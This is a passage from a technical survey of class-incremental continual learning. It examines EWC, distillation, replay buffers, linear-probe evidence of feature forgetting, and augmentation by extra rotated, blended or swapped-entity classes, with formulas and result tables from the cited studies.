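$F_i$ measures how much a small change in the weight would alter the network's predictions on the old images. In a Bayesian interpretation of the penalty, learning task 1 produces a probability distribution over the network's weights, which serves as the starting belief for task 2. EWC approximates this distribution with a separate bell curve for each weight, centered on $\theta_i^*$ and narrower for larger $F_i$, and ignores how the weights interact.

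We can work out which features this protects. The gradient that reaches feature $k$ is

$$\frac{\partial \log p(y \mid x)}{\partial f_k} = w_{y,k} - \sum_c p(c \mid x)\, w_{c,k}.$$

If the head gives feature $k$ the same weight for every class, the gradient is zero, and the layers that compute the feature gain no importance from it. A network trained on cats and dogs might respond to paws, but paws don't help tell the two animals apart, so training wouldn't lead the head to weight them differently for each. EWC would then leave the paw feature unprotected. It protects a feature such as slit pupils only to the extent that the head uses it to tell cats from dogs.

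Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on Atari games and on handwritten digits whose pixels they shuffled differently for each task. In the digit experiment, all tasks used the same ten labels, so the network never had to separate classes from different tasks.

Results also depend on how the importance is calculated, as van de Ven (2025) shows in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*. Two popular software libraries add up the gradients of a batch of images before squaring them, so gradients with opposite signs cancel. On CIFAR-10 split into five tasks, with the task known, accuracy was 83.4% with this shortcut, 84.9% with the exact calculation, and 69.5% with no protection. On handwritten digits, the best $\lambda$ for the shortcut was orders of magnitude larger than for the exact calculation. Some published EWC results may therefore be too low because researchers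 copied a $\lambda$ from a paper that calculated importance differently.

### Protecting the outputs

Distillation lets the weights change as long as the network's answers stay similar. Li and Hoiem (2016) applied it to sequences of tasks in *Learning without Forgetting*. Before training on task 2, they run the old network on the new images and record the probabilities it gives to the old classes. They then add outputs for the new classes, train those alone for a while, and finally train the whole network on the sum of two losses. One is the usual loss for the new classes. The other is

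$$L_{\text{old}} = -\sum_{c\,\in\,\text{old}} q_c \log \hat{q}_c, \qquad q_c = \frac{p_c^{1/T}}{\sum_k p_k^{1/T}},$$

where $p_c$ are the recorded probabilities and $\hat{q}_c$ comes from the current network in the same way. The temperature $T$ gives small probabilities more influence. With $T = 2$, Li and Hoiem's choice, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.75 and 0.25. If the old network considered a certain cow 90% cat and 10% dog, the old outputs have to keep giving this answer while the new outputs learn "cow".

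The method needs no old images, but this is also its weakness. Cows don't have slit pupils, so unchanged answers on cows are little evidence of how the network will respond to slit pupils. Li and Hoiem acknowledge that the new images may represent the old task poorly. *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022) notes that distillation can help if the old and new tasks look alike.

Distillation mainly reduces feature forgetting, but also helps the old head keep fitting the features. Li and Hoiem used separate outputs for each task and did not require the network to choose among all classes. When Ni and colleagues did require this, distillation preserved the features within tasks, but most of the confusion between tasks remained.

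### What protection cannot teach

Lesort, Stoian and Filliat (2019) argue in *Regularization Shortcomings for Continual Learning* that protecting old weights can never be enough for class-incremental learning. Suppose task 1 is to tell white cats from black cats, and task 2 is to tell white dogs from black dogs. Colour solves both tasks, so the network never has to learn what a cat is. If it learns only colour, then even perfectly protecting the weights from task 1 preserves just a colour detector, which can't tell a white cat from a white dog.

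Their proof concerns the comparison between an old class $i$ and a new class $j$. To classify an old image $x$ correctly, the network needs

$$w_i \cdot f(x) > w_j \cdot f(x).$$

The training loss never measures this inequality, because $w_j$ doesn't exist yet during task 1 and $x$ is no longer in the training data during task 2. Protecting the weights that solved task 1 therefore does nothing to make the inequality true.

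In one example, four classes (A, B, C and D) are each represented by a single point. The network learns A and B in task 1, and C and D in task 2. The weight vectors of A and B stay fixed during task 2.

| Class | Features | Weight vector | Own score | Score of the other class in its task | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−1, 1) | (−1, 0) | 1 | −1 | 4 (class D) |
| B | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 | −1 | 3 (class C) |
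| C | (0, −2) | (1, 2) | −4 | −6 | 0 (classes A and B) |
| D | (−3, −2) | (−1, 3) | −3 | −7 | 3 (class A) |

Each point's correct class scores higher than the other class in its task, but every point is misclassified when all four classes are considered. Training task 2 with a softmax over all four classes could correct the errors on C and D, but not those on A and B.

The proof assumes that the network keeps no old images, that each task has at least two classes, and that protection preserves only the comparisons within old tasks. The example also assumes that the head learns its weight vectors by contrasting classes. But the features in the table separate all four points, and the head would classify them all correctly if each class had a weight vector of length 1 pointing towards its own data point. Each of these vectors could be computed from its own class alone, so the argument about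 the head doesn't apply to classifiers that describe each class by its average, provided the features stay the same. The argument about features still applies to the white cats and white dogs, because no head can separate them by colour.

The proof also shows only that nothing enforces the inequality, which may still hold by luck or because the features are broad. Lesort and colleagues make the stronger claim that a network must have both classes available at the same time to learn features that separate them. Mushtaq and colleagues' experiment with alternating tasks suggests that this requirement is too strict for networks trained with labels, as long as the old classes keep returning.

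Lesort and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits, then items of clothing, then Japanese characters, with ten classes in each task. When the task was known, EWC and two other protection methods clearly outperformed fine-tuning. When the network had to choose among all 30 classes, these methods did little better than fine-tuning, while replay with 100 stored images per class worked well in both cases. The researchers had chosen the strength of EWC's protection for the first case and reused it in the second, so better settings might have narrowed the gap.

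### Do protected networks keep learning?

A network can also avoid forgetting by hardly changing. *On the Stability-Plasticity Dilemma of Class-Incremental Learning* (Kim and Han, 2023) examines whether this happens. Kim and Han trained a ResNet-18 on 500 ImageNet classes and then on five more groups of 100, with 20 stored images per old class. After each stage, they froze a copy of the feature extractor and trained a new head on the full training data for all 1,000 classes. This linear probe also tests whether the features separate classes from different tasks.

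The table gives accuracy in per cent. LUCIR, PODNet and AFC combine replay with forms of distillation that limit how much the features themselves change. In the frozen version, only the head learns after the first stage.

| Method | Probe after the first stage | Probe after the last stage | Own head after the last stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with replay | 60.4 | 52.2 | 31.5 |
| iCaRL | 61.8 | 53.9 | 17.2 |
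| LUCIR | 62.1 | 62.8 | 41.0 |
| PODNet | 62.9 | 62.6 | 58.6 |
| AFC | 62.9 | 62.9 | 59.0 |
| Frozen extractor | 62.9 | 62.9 | 60.5 |
| Joint training | 60.4 | 70.8 | 70.8 |

The features of LUCIR, PODNet and AFC were no more useful after 1,000 classes than after 500, and two other methods showed the same pattern. AFC's features hardly changed in any layer. LUCIR learned something about each new group of classes but lost it when the next group arrived.

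The frozen network had a higher final accuracy than every published method Kim and Han tested, except one that adds a new feature extractor for each task. They present this as a flaw in how the field measures progress, because a method that learns no new features can score so well.

The frozen network also lost little accuracy from the missing guarantee that Lesort and colleagues identified. It used no stored images and trained the weight vectors for each new group by comparing only the classes in that group, yet its head came within 2.4 points of the probe. The head scored classes by angle, which limits how far scores from different rounds can drift apart, and features learned from 500 classes were evidently broad enough to separate many others.

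The remaining gap to joint training is 7.9 points. This gap comes from features the extractor never learned and from the ordinary benefit of training it on twice as many classes and images. Forgetting explains none of the gap, because the features were frozen.

A model that starts with half of all classes can easily do well without learning much afterwards. In *Towards More Objective Evaluation of Class Incremental Learning*, Cha, Kwak and colleagues (2022) therefore also tested methods on 100 ImageNet classes split into ten equal tasks. They too trained probes on the full data for all classes. Every method except joint training used replay. SSIL uses separate softmaxes for old and new classes.

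| Method | Probe after task 1 | Probe after task 10 | Own head after task 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with replay | 33.1 | 56.1 | 37.2 |
| BiC | 27.2 | 61.6 | 44.6 |
| PODNet | 28.3 | 53.4 | 50.7 |
| SSIL | 31.7 | 55.4 | 53.1 |
| AFC | 29.9 | 55.7 | 54.9 |
| Joint training | | 74.3 | 75.6 |

Here the features improved by about 25 points, so Kim and Han's result does not hold for every way of dividing the classes. But the features improved almost as much under fine-tuning with replay. AFC's final accuracy was 18 points higher than fine-tuning's, yet its features were no better, so its advantage came from the head. BiC had the best features of the incremental methods but one of the weaker heads.

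AFC's own head scored less than a point below its probe, so nearly all of AFC's shortfall of about 19 points against joint training came from the features rather than the head.

When Cha and colleagues put 50 classes in the first task, the probe accuracy of PODNet, SSIL and AFC rose by only about five points over the later tasks. They also found that the methods differed in how well they trained on the first task, before any protection against forgetting applied. When PODNet's training on the first task was shortened so that its initial features matched SSIL's, its final accuracy fell from 64.4% to 60.9%, just below SSIL's 61.7%. Some of the reported differences between methods therefore come from ordinary training.

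### How replay works

Replay gives the network data from earlier tasks, which Lesort's proof assumes it lacks. In his thesis *Continual Learning* (Lesort, 2020), he argues that stored or regenerated data let a network compare classes from different tasks and reassess old data using what it has learned since.

The first step is choosing which images to keep. iCaRL divides a fixed budget of images equally among the classes seen so far. With a budget of 2,000, it can keep 200 per class after ten classes and 20 after a hundred. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019) describes the selection procedure, called herding. For each class, iCaRL picks images one at a time so that the average of their feature vectors stays as close as possible to the average for the whole class. When the quota per class shrinks, it discards the images it picked last.

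*Revisiting Distillation and Incremental Classifier Learning* (2018) found that choosing images at random worked just as well as herding. One reason is that herding picks a set of images that matches the class average under the current features, and the set may no longer match after the features change. *Uniform Herding* (Subedi, 2026) addresses this by selecting again after every task, using the current features and a larger pool of candidates. With this change, herding beat random selection by 2.4 points on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, though only over three training runs.

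In the second step, training mixes old images into the batches of new ones. Subedi adds 64 stored images to every 128 new ones. In the last of the ten tasks, a batch contains on average 12.8 images of each new class but only 0.7 of each old class, a ratio of 18 to 1. Training uses each stored image about 80 times during this task, roughly as often as each new image, but it has 450 different images of each new class and only about 22 of each old one. Showing the same old images more often doesn't make up for having so few. Doubling the number of stored images in each batch raised final accuracy by 0.2 points, while doubling the total number of images stored raised it by 3.3.

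The old images act on all three failures:

- **Feature forgetting:** The loss on old images rises if training damages the features they need, so training has a reason to preserve slit pupils.
- **Features that never formed:** If the softmax covers all classes, the network has to tell stored cats from new cows, and paws and hooves become useful for the first time. It has to learn this distinction from a few cats.
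- **Readout misalignment:** Images of cats raise the head's score for "cat" again, but the imbalance in each batch still favours the new classes.

The last step is prediction. Rebuffi and colleagues ignore the trained head here and assign an image to the class whose stored images have the nearest average feature vector:

$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\min_c \lVert f(x) - \mu_c \rVert.$$

Nearest-average classifiers recompute the averages $\mu_c$ with the current extractor, so the averages move with the features, unlike the head's old weight vectors. Subedi compared the two kinds of prediction on the same trained networks. Nearest averages gave 44.0% accuracy and 17.2 points of forgetting, while the head gave 33.5% and 47.6 points. The features were identical, so the 10.5-point difference in accuracy is entirely due to the readout.

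GDumb (Prabhu, Torr and Dokania, 2020) reduced replay to its simplest form. It collects a balanced store of images and trains a new network from scratch on that store alone whenever a classifier is required. It matched or beat many of the more elaborate methods of the time. The new network has no earlier learning to forget and trains on all the classes together, so its main limitation is the small number of images.

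### Why small buffers mislead the head

The main finding of *Heads collapse, features stay* (Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann, December 2025) is that a replay buffer too small to train a good head may still preserve the features. The paper calls a drop in the network's own accuracy on an old task "shallow" forgetting, and the forgetting that a linear probe detects "deep" forgetting. In the class-incremental experiments, a single probe covered all the classes.

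Lanzillotta and colleagues trained networks on ten tasks from CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and CUB-200, a set of bird photographs, and varied the share of old images stored in a buffer. Every task contributed equally to each batch, which removed the imbalance between old and new classes. Small buffers prevented most deep forgetting. Shallow forgetting fell much more slowly as the buffer grew, and the gap closed only when the buffer held nearly all the old data. Three other replay methods, including iCaRL, showed the same gap.

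The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points, in a harder variant where a ResNet learned CIFAR-100 in four tasks and its features passed through a layer with only ten dimensions. The buffer held 5% of the old images, or 25 per class.

| Setting | Own head | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Class-incremental | 52.3 | 26.2 |
| Domain-incremental | 46.4 | 35.1 |
| Task-incremental | 18.5 | 14.9 |

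In the class-incremental case, the probe lost 26 points, half as much as the head. That is still a large loss, so a small buffer doesn't protect the features well when the layer is this narrow.

The theoretical explanation starts from neural collapse. In the current training data, the differences between each class's average feature vector and the overall average span a subspace $S$. Once the features have collapsed, the head's weight vectors also lie in $S$, so the loss can only change the part of the features inside $S$.

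Without replay, the averages of old classes leave $S$ soon after a new task begins, as do those of classes the network has never seen. The remaining separation between two old classes then lies outside $S$. The loss no longer affects it, but weight decay multiplies it by $1 - \eta\lambda$ at every step, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\lambda$ is now the strength of weight decay. With the settings for CIFAR-100 ($\eta = 0.1$, $\lambda = 0.0001$ and about 15,600 steps per task), this would leave about 86% of the separation after one more task and 25% after nine, if the theory held throughout training.

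To measure how well two classes separate, Lanzillotta and colleagues compare the distance between their averages with the spread around them:

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2)}.$$

They model the features of an old class under replay as a mixture. A share $\pi$ behaves as if the network had trained on all the old data, and the rest as if it had trained on none. After long training, the ratio then becomes proportional to

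$$\Big(\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\Big)^2.$$

This is above zero for any buffer that gives a positive $\pi$, so the classes never merge completely. But it can be very small, falling from 1 at $\pi = 0.5$ to 0.012 at $\pi = 0.1$. The theory doesn't predict how $\pi$ depends on buffer size, so the claim that small buffers are enough rests on the experiments.

The head fails for a different reason. Suppose that all stored cats have collapsed to the point (1, 0) and all stored cows to (−1, 0), and that the head answers "cat" when $w \cdot f(x)$ is positive. The weight vectors (1, 0) and (1, 2) both classify every stored image correctly, so the stored images give no reason to prefer either. New images of cats vary more. A cat at (1, −1) scores 1 with the first vector but −1 with the second, so the second vector misclassifies it as a cow. The features separate the two animals along the first dimension, but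 training on the stored images doesn't teach the head to ignore the second dimension.

A small buffer makes this worse because a network can collapse a few images more tightly than many. The averages of the stored images also lie further out than the true class averages. Lanzillotta and colleagues tested both distortions on Tiny ImageNet by building linear classifiers from class averages and spreads. Replacing the true averages with those of the stored images lowered accuracy, and so did ignoring the true spread. A classifier that took both the averages and the spread from the buffer did worse than the network's own head. The researchers suggest correcting these distortions instead of storing more images, but leave the method to future work.

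These results show that replay can preserve features, but not that those features were sufficient. Deep forgetting measures a drop in accuracy, so it can't detect features that never formed. The probes by Kim and Han and by Cha and colleagues are more informative here because they compare the features with those from joint training. Both studies found large gaps.

Kim and Han's results also conflict with the claim that small buffers are enough. With 20 stored images per class, about 1.6% of the data, fine-tuning with replay lowered the probe's accuracy by 8 points. Lanzillotta and colleagues' features may have lasted better because their batches were balanced.

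### Storage, privacy and generated examples

Kirkpatrick and colleagues objected to replay because the store of old examples has to grow with the number of tasks. A fixed limit avoids this but leaves fewer images for each class. Small photographs need little storage. Two thousand uncompressed CIFAR-100 images take up about 6 megabytes, compared with about 45 for the weights of a ResNet-18. At the usual resolution of 224 by 224 pixels, 20 uncompressed images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes take up about 3 gigabytes, nearly seventy times as much as the ResNet-18's weights. The stated limit can also understate the storage needed. Subedi's method replays 2,000 images but chooses them from a stored pool of up to 6,000.

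A smaller buffer doesn't solve the privacy problem, since a rule against keeping patients' images applies to 20 images as much as to 20,000. Li and Hoiem point out that old data may also be proprietary or may not have been kept.

Generative replay avoids storing old images by training a second network to produce images that resemble them. When a new task arrives, the classifier trains on real images from that task and generated images of earlier classes. In principle, this can repair the same failures as stored images, but only for cues that the generator reproduces. If the generated cats have blurred paws, the classifier can't learn from them that paws separate cats from cows. The generator also learns its tasks in sequence and can forget them, so it usually has to train on its own earlier output. Its errors can then accumulate. Generative replay doesn't guarantee privacy, because a generator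 can reproduce some of its training images closely.

Feature vectors are easier to generate than images, and some methods, such as Zhu and colleagues' prototype method, store only an average vector for each class. Training on a feature vector changes only the layers it passes through. Vectors fed in just before the head can therefore improve how the head separates old classes from new ones, but they can't add a missing feature to the extractor or restore a lost one. They also become outdated when the extractor changes.

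### How close does replay come to joint training?

Recent methods with small buffers still perform far worse than joint training when the network starts from random weights. The table shows Subedi's 2026 results on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, with each image assigned to the class whose average feature vector is nearest.

| Images available for replay | Final accuracy (%) | Forgetting (points) |
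|---|---|---|
| 500 | 34.0 | 30.5 |
| 2,000 | 44.0 | 17.2 |
| 4,000 | 47.3 | 13.3 |

Subedi's version of iCaRL reached 42.3% with 2,000 images, so ten years of refinements to this kind of replay have added little in this comparison. The study did not include a jointly trained network, but Ni and colleagues trained one that reached 77.4% on the same dataset. The gap is about 30 points, but the comparison is rough because the two studies trained their networks differently.

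Replay comes much closer to incremental joint training when buffers are large and tasks are easier. In Hess and colleagues' 2026 experiment on ImageNet-100, replay with the largest buffer came within 1.5 points of it, but the experiment did not require the buffer to supply a missing contrast between classes.

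## Can training teach features beyond the current task?

Replay lets a network compare old classes with new ones, but only after the new ones arrive. Another approach is to make each task harder than necessary, so that the network learns features it doesn't need yet. This also directly tests the idea that networks lack certain features because their tasks didn't require them. If that is right, a harder task should produce the missing features, and these should help with later classes.

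### Four orientations, four classes

PASS, the prototype method from Zhu and colleagues, makes tasks harder by adding copies of every training image rotated by 90, 180 and 270 degrees. It treats each orientation of a class as a separate class, so a task with $K$ classes becomes one with $4K$. At test time, the model chooses only among the $K$ upright classes.

This changes which cues are worth learning. Paws don't help to tell cats from dogs, but they show which way up a cat is, because they are at the bottom of an upright picture and at the top of an upside-down one. Fur colour doesn't show this, because it is the same in all four orientations. So rotation encourages the network to learn the parts of an animal and how they are arranged, and some of these features may later separate cats from cows.

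A more common way to use rotation is to add a second output that predicts the angle, while the main output has to give the same class at every angle. This puts conflicting demands on the features, because predicting the angle requires information about orientation that the class prediction has to ignore. Giving each orientation its own class loosens the requirement to ignore orientation.

PASS stores no old images. After each task, it keeps one mean feature vector $\mu_k$ for each class, and in later rounds it creates stand-ins for the old classes by adding random noise:

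$$\tilde{z}_k = \mu_k + r\,e, \qquad r^2 = \frac{1}{K_1 d} \sum_{k=1}^{K_1} \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_k).$$

Here $e$ is a vector of standard Gaussian noise, $d$ is the number of feature dimensions, and $\Sigma_k$ describes the spread of class $k$ in the first task, which has $K_1$ classes. The scale $r$ is therefore the typical spread of a class along one dimension. The head trains on these stand-ins together with the features of new images, so the stand-ins counteract the drop in old classes' scores caused by training on new classes.

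The stored means become outdated if the extractor changes. PASS limits this change with a form of distillation that penalises the distance between the old and new extractors' features for each new image. Rotation is meant to supply features that would not otherwise form, distillation reduces feature forgetting, and the stored means keep the head balanced.

### A test on unseen classes

To test rotation by itself, Zhu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on four of CIFAR-10's classes, or on 40 of CIFAR-100's, and then froze the feature extractor. They added the remaining classes in steps and assigned each test image to the class with the nearest mean feature vector. Any improvement on the new classes therefore had to come from features learned on the original ones.

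The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the steps, with all classes seen so far as candidates.

| Dataset | Test images | Ordinary training | With rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | New classes | 18.8 | 50.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | All classes | 64.3 | 73.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | New classes | 30.5 | 41.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | All classes | 52.9 | 55.7 |

Rotation greatly improved accuracy on the new classes, but the overall average on CIFAR-100 rose by less than three points. One reason is that this average includes the original classes at every step, even the first, when there are no new ones. After the last step, overall accuracy was 43.5% with rotation and 39.4% without.

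Accuracy on the new classes rose by 8.6 points at that stage. These make up 60 of the 100 classes, so their gain alone would have raised overall accuracy by 5.1 points. Overall accuracy rose by only 4.1 points, so accuracy on the original classes must have fallen by about 2.6 points. The network with rotation evidently assigned more images to the new classes, including some that belonged to the original ones.

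Zhu and colleagues repeated the test with similar settings in their later paper on PASS++ and broke the final accuracy down further. These are the CIFAR-100 figures, in per cent.

| Test images | Candidate classes | Ordinary training | With rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 original classes | The same 40 | 76.6 | 80.6 |
| 40 original classes | All 100 | 66.4 | 65.6 |
| 60 new classes | The same 60 | 40.6 | 52.1 |
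| 60 new classes | All 100 | 31.0 | 46.9 |
| All classes | All 100 | 45.2 | 54.4 |

When the candidates include only the classes in an image's own group, accuracy rises by 4.0 points for the original classes and 11.5 for the new ones. Weighted by the number of classes, these gains contribute 0.4 × 4.0 + 0.6 × 11.5 = 8.5 points of the overall 9.3-point gain.

Only the remaining 0.8 points come from less confusion between the two groups. Rotation made the network less likely to mistake new images for original classes, but more likely to mistake original images for new classes. On CIFAR-10, by the same calculation, 4.1 of the 9.1 points come from less confusion between the groups.

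Rotation clearly produced features that separate classes the network was not trained on, but the evidence is mixed on whether these features also separate old classes from new ones.

The size of the effect is uncertain too. Overall accuracy rose by 4.1 points in the first CIFAR-100 test and by 9.3 in the second, although the settings hardly differed. With only the original 40 classes as candidates, rotation raised accuracy by 0.2 points in the first test and by 4.0 in the second. The first result suggests that rotation broadened the features without improving classification on the original task, while the second suggests that it did both.

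### Better features need a working head

In the full method, the extractor continues to train. The table shows final accuracy (%) on CIFAR-100 when the first task has half the classes and the rest arrive in 5, 10 or 20 further tasks.

| Training | 5 tasks | 10 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 14.3 | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| Distillation and rotation | 17.2 | 8.5 | 8.6 |
| Distillation and stored means | 50.2 | 39.8 | 38.6 |
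| All three | 55.7 | 49.0 | 48.5 |

Rotation adds five to ten points with the stored means but only two or three without them. Without the means, the head almost never predicts an old class, so better features help little. Adding rotation to the other two parts also reduces forgetting, from 35.7 to 30.3 points with ten further tasks.

Testing rotation only with an uncorrected head would therefore have made narrow features look unimportant. The stored means bring a larger gain than rotation, which fits the earlier evidence that readout misalignment causes much of the immediate drop in accuracy.

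### Classes made by blending

In their dual-augmentation paper, Zhu and colleagues create extra classes by blending images. They take an image $x_a$ of one class and an image $x_b$ of another and compute

$$x_{ab} = \lambda x_a + (1-\lambda)\, x_b, \qquad 0.4 \le \lambda \le 0.6.$$

A picture that is half cat and half dog then belongs to its own new class. $K$ classes give $K(K-1)/2$ possible pairs, so a task of ten classes can gain 45 extra classes. The extra outputs are removed from the head at the end of each round. The technique resembles Mixup, a standard training method that also blends images but adds no classes. Mixup labels the blended image as, for example, 70% cat and 30% dog.

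The idea came from a study of which directions in feature space change most. Zhu and colleagues trained a network on 50 classes of CIFAR-100 and then on the other 50. Before and after the second half, they decomposed the features of the old images as

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i) f(x_i)^\top = \sum_{j=1}^{d} \lambda_j\, u_j u_j^\top,$$

where each $u_j$ is a direction and the eigenvalue $\lambda_j$ measures how strongly the features extend along it. They ranked the directions by eigenvalue and compared those with the same rank. The strongest directions had changed least, so they looked for a way to make more directions strong. Blended classes did this, while Mixup weakened several of the leading directions.

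Comparing directions by rank can exaggerate how much the weak ones change. If two eigenvalues are nearly equal, as is common among weak directions, a tiny change in the features can swap their order, and the comparison then pairs two unrelated directions. The study therefore gives a reason to try blending, but doesn't establish that weak directions are the ones the network forgets.

With ten further tasks on CIFAR-100, blended classes raised final accuracy from 34.7% to 41.6% when the method stored only class means. The gain was smaller, from 42.1% to 45.1%, when the method also stored the spread of each class, which trains the head better. Using Mixup instead of blended classes gave lower accuracy than using neither. Because the two techniques use similar images, this is good evidence that the extra classes matter, not just the altered images. The comparison is imperfect because Mixup also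 uses a wider range of blends and softer labels.

Blended classes also helped a network trained on CIFAR-10 to recognise images from outside its classes. Averaged over four other datasets, the network ranked an image from its own classes above an outside image 94.3% of the time, compared with 88.6% for ordinary training and 89.9% for Mixup. Kim and colleagues linked this ability to finding the right task for an image. But two of the four datasets contain handwritten digits and clothing, which differ from CIFAR-10's photographs much more than photographs of cows differ from photographs of cats.

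### Hard relations from easy ones

For text, Wang and colleagues designed extra classes to stop a network from relying on particular shortcuts. For example, a network might recognise the relation "child" because both entities are people. Swapping the two entity markers reverses the relation without changing the entities or the words. With the swapped sentences as a separate class, the network has to learn which person is the parent. The method skips relations that have no direction, such as "spouse".

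The second technique creates extra classes by joining the part of one sentence that contains its first entity to the part of a sentence from another relation that contains its second entity. Together, the two techniques can turn a task with eight relations into one with twenty classes. The network trains on the extra classes only when it first learns a task, before it replays stored sentences.

The table shows final accuracy in per cent with ten stored sentences per relation.

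| Method | FewRel | FewRel, extra classes | TACRED | TACRED, extra classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMAR | 83.6 | 84.7 | 76.1 | 78.1 |
| RP-CRE | 82.8 | 83.8 | 75.3 | 76.2 |

The gains are about one point in three cases and two in the fourth. Joint training averages an F1 score of about 90 on FewRel, so the extra classes close roughly a sixth of the gap between EMAR and joint training.

The features themselves improved more. In the retrieval test that Wang and colleagues ran before any forgetting could occur, EMAR's precision on moderately forgotten FewRel relations rose from 73.9% to 83.0%. When training introduced "spouse", the F1 score for "mother" fell by 4 points instead of 14. On the most forgotten TACRED relations, however, precision rose only from 30.1% to 33.5%, about half of what joint training reaches. The network therefore learned some of the missing distinctions from the extra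 classes, but still separated the hardest relations poorly.

Leaving out the classes made by swapping markers lowered EMAR's accuracy on FewRel by 0.8 points, compared with 0.4 points for those made by joining sentences. Wang and colleagues suspect that the joined sentences help less because they don't read naturally.

### Contrast with a slower copy

InfoCL tries to make the features retain more information without inventing classes. *Online continual learning through mutual information maximization* (Guo, Liu and Zhao, 2022) had already proposed maximising mutual information as a remedy. In InfoCL, Song and colleagues start from the assumption that features hold more information about the input early in training. They keep a second copy of the network whose weights $\theta'$ follow the main network's weights $\theta$ slowly:

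$$\theta' \leftarrow \eta\,\theta' + (1-\eta)\,\theta, \qquad \text{for example } \eta = 0.99.$$

For a sentence with features $z_i$, the extra loss is

$$-\sum_{p\,\in\,P(i)} \log \frac{e^{\,z_i \cdot \tilde{z}_p / \tau}}{\sum_j e^{\,z_i \cdot \tilde{z}_j / \tau}},$$

where $\tilde{z}$ are features from the slow copy, $P(i)$ contains sentences of the same class, and $\tau$ is a temperature. The loss pulls a sentence's features towards the slow copy's features for its own class and away from those for other classes. In its original form, this type of loss compares two views of the same input, and lowering it raises a lower bound on the mutual information between their features.

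InfoCL's version compares sentences of the same class, which weakens the information-theoretic argument. Pulling two sentences together because they share a class doesn't preserve the details that differ between them, and a later task might need those details. With images, the loss would pull long-haired and short-haired cats together. The slow copy also isn't very old, since with $\eta = 0.99$ the weights from 300 updates earlier contribute only about 5% to it.

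The measured benefit is small. The table gives final accuracy in per cent on four text datasets, with ten stored examples per class. InfoCL also uses contrast during replay and adds small perturbations to the stored sentences to reduce overfitting.

| Version | FewRel | TACRED | MAVEN | HWU64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full InfoCL | 85.4 | 78.2 | 75.3 | 84.1 |
| Without contrast on new tasks | 84.9 | 77.6 | 74.7 | 83.4 |
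| Without contrast during replay | 85.0 | 78.1 | 75.1 | 83.7 |
| Without disturbed sentences | 84.8 | 77.9 | 75.0 | 83.6 |

Removing the contrast on new tasks from InfoCL lowers its score by 0.5 to 0.7 points. On FewRel, removing the disturbed sentences lowers it slightly more, although they are meant to reduce overfitting to the stored examples, not to broaden the features. On the 16 FewRel relations that are easiest to confuse, the full InfoCL method scored 78.6%, compared with 75.3% for CRL, another replay method. Broader features should help on these relations, but this comparison tests all of InfoCL's parts together.

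### Why do the gains differ so much?

Rotation raised accuracy on unseen CIFAR-10 classes by more than 30 points, while the text methods gained about one. The frozen-extractor test especially favours broad features, because the extractor can't learn any features it lacks after the first round. The average also covers only the new classes, so it leaves out any losses on the original ones.

If the extractor keeps training, it can learn some of the missing features later, especially with replay. Wang and colleagues varied the number of sentences stored for replay. On FewRel, the extra classes raised EMAR's accuracy by 2.8 points with five sentences per relation, 1.1 with ten and 0.7 with twenty. The encoder was the same each time, so the larger store must have either helped the network learn some of the same distinctions or made them less important.

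The encoder probably matters too. BERT can already encode distinctions that a single task doesn't teach, whereas the image networks started from random weights. The text experiments don't isolate this effect, because they never compare BERT with an untrained encoder under the same conditions. Their baselines are also much closer to joint training than those of the image experiments without stored examples, which leaves less room for any method to improve.

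The gains are not always small when a method uses replay. *Essentials for Class Incremental Learning* (Mittal, Galesso and Brox, 2021) reports a gain of more than five points in image classification from changing only the regularisation, with 2,000 stored images.

### Would any good regulariser do?

Mittal and colleagues trained a ResNet-32 on 50 classes of CIFAR-100 and then on the rest in five further tasks. They added four techniques that usually improve ordinary classifiers:

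- **Self-distillation** trains a network to match the outputs of an earlier version of itself.
- **Heavy augmentation** crops the images, covers parts of them, and changes their shape and colour.
- **Label smoothing** replaces a target of 100% for the correct class with a slightly lower one and spreads the rest over the other classes.
- **Mixup** blends both the images and their labels.

The table gives average accuracy over all stages, in per cent. The third column shows how many points a linear probe on the final features fell short of joint training. The last column gives the percentage of images for which the network's scores, excluding the highest, still pointed to the right group of related classes.

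| Technique | Average accuracy | Probe's shortfall | Related classes recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.4 | 9.7 | 34.8 |
| Self-distillation | 67.2 | 8.9 | 37.3 |
| Heavy augmentation | 71.7 | 6.7 | 47.7 |
| Label smoothing | 63.1 | 12.8 | 24.3 |
| Mixup | 62.3 | 16.0 | 31.6 |

Better regularisation in general can't explain these results, because label smoothing and Mixup lowered accuracy. They also left the network with less information about how classes relate to one another, such as whether an animal resembles a dog more than a truck. The probe shows that they damaged the features, not just the head. Mixup was also harmful when Zhu and colleagues used it without stored images.

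A stronger rival explanation is that the gains come from more augmentation. Heavy augmentation adds no classes, yet it raised average accuracy by 5.2 points. Any classifier trained on more varied images would probably show part of this gain. The rotation experiments don't rule out this explanation either, since they compare rotation classes with no rotation. To isolate the effect of the extra classes, a better control would train one network on rotated images with their original labels and another on the same images with a separate label for each orientation. Even this control would change more than the number of classes, because giving upside-down images their original labels could make the first network ignore orientation.

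Mittal and colleagues also found that longer training on the first task harmed later learning. When they extended it from 100 to 500 passes through the data and kept all later training the same, average accuracy fell from 65.4% to 62.9% and the probe's shortfall grew from 9.0 to 10.0 points. This fits the idea that features narrow late in training, although ordinary overfitting to the first task would produce similar results.

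### A better first task?

The regularisers that helped did so mainly through their effect on the first task, which contained half of all the classes. Perhaps later accuracy is higher only because these methods produce a more accurate classifier at the start.

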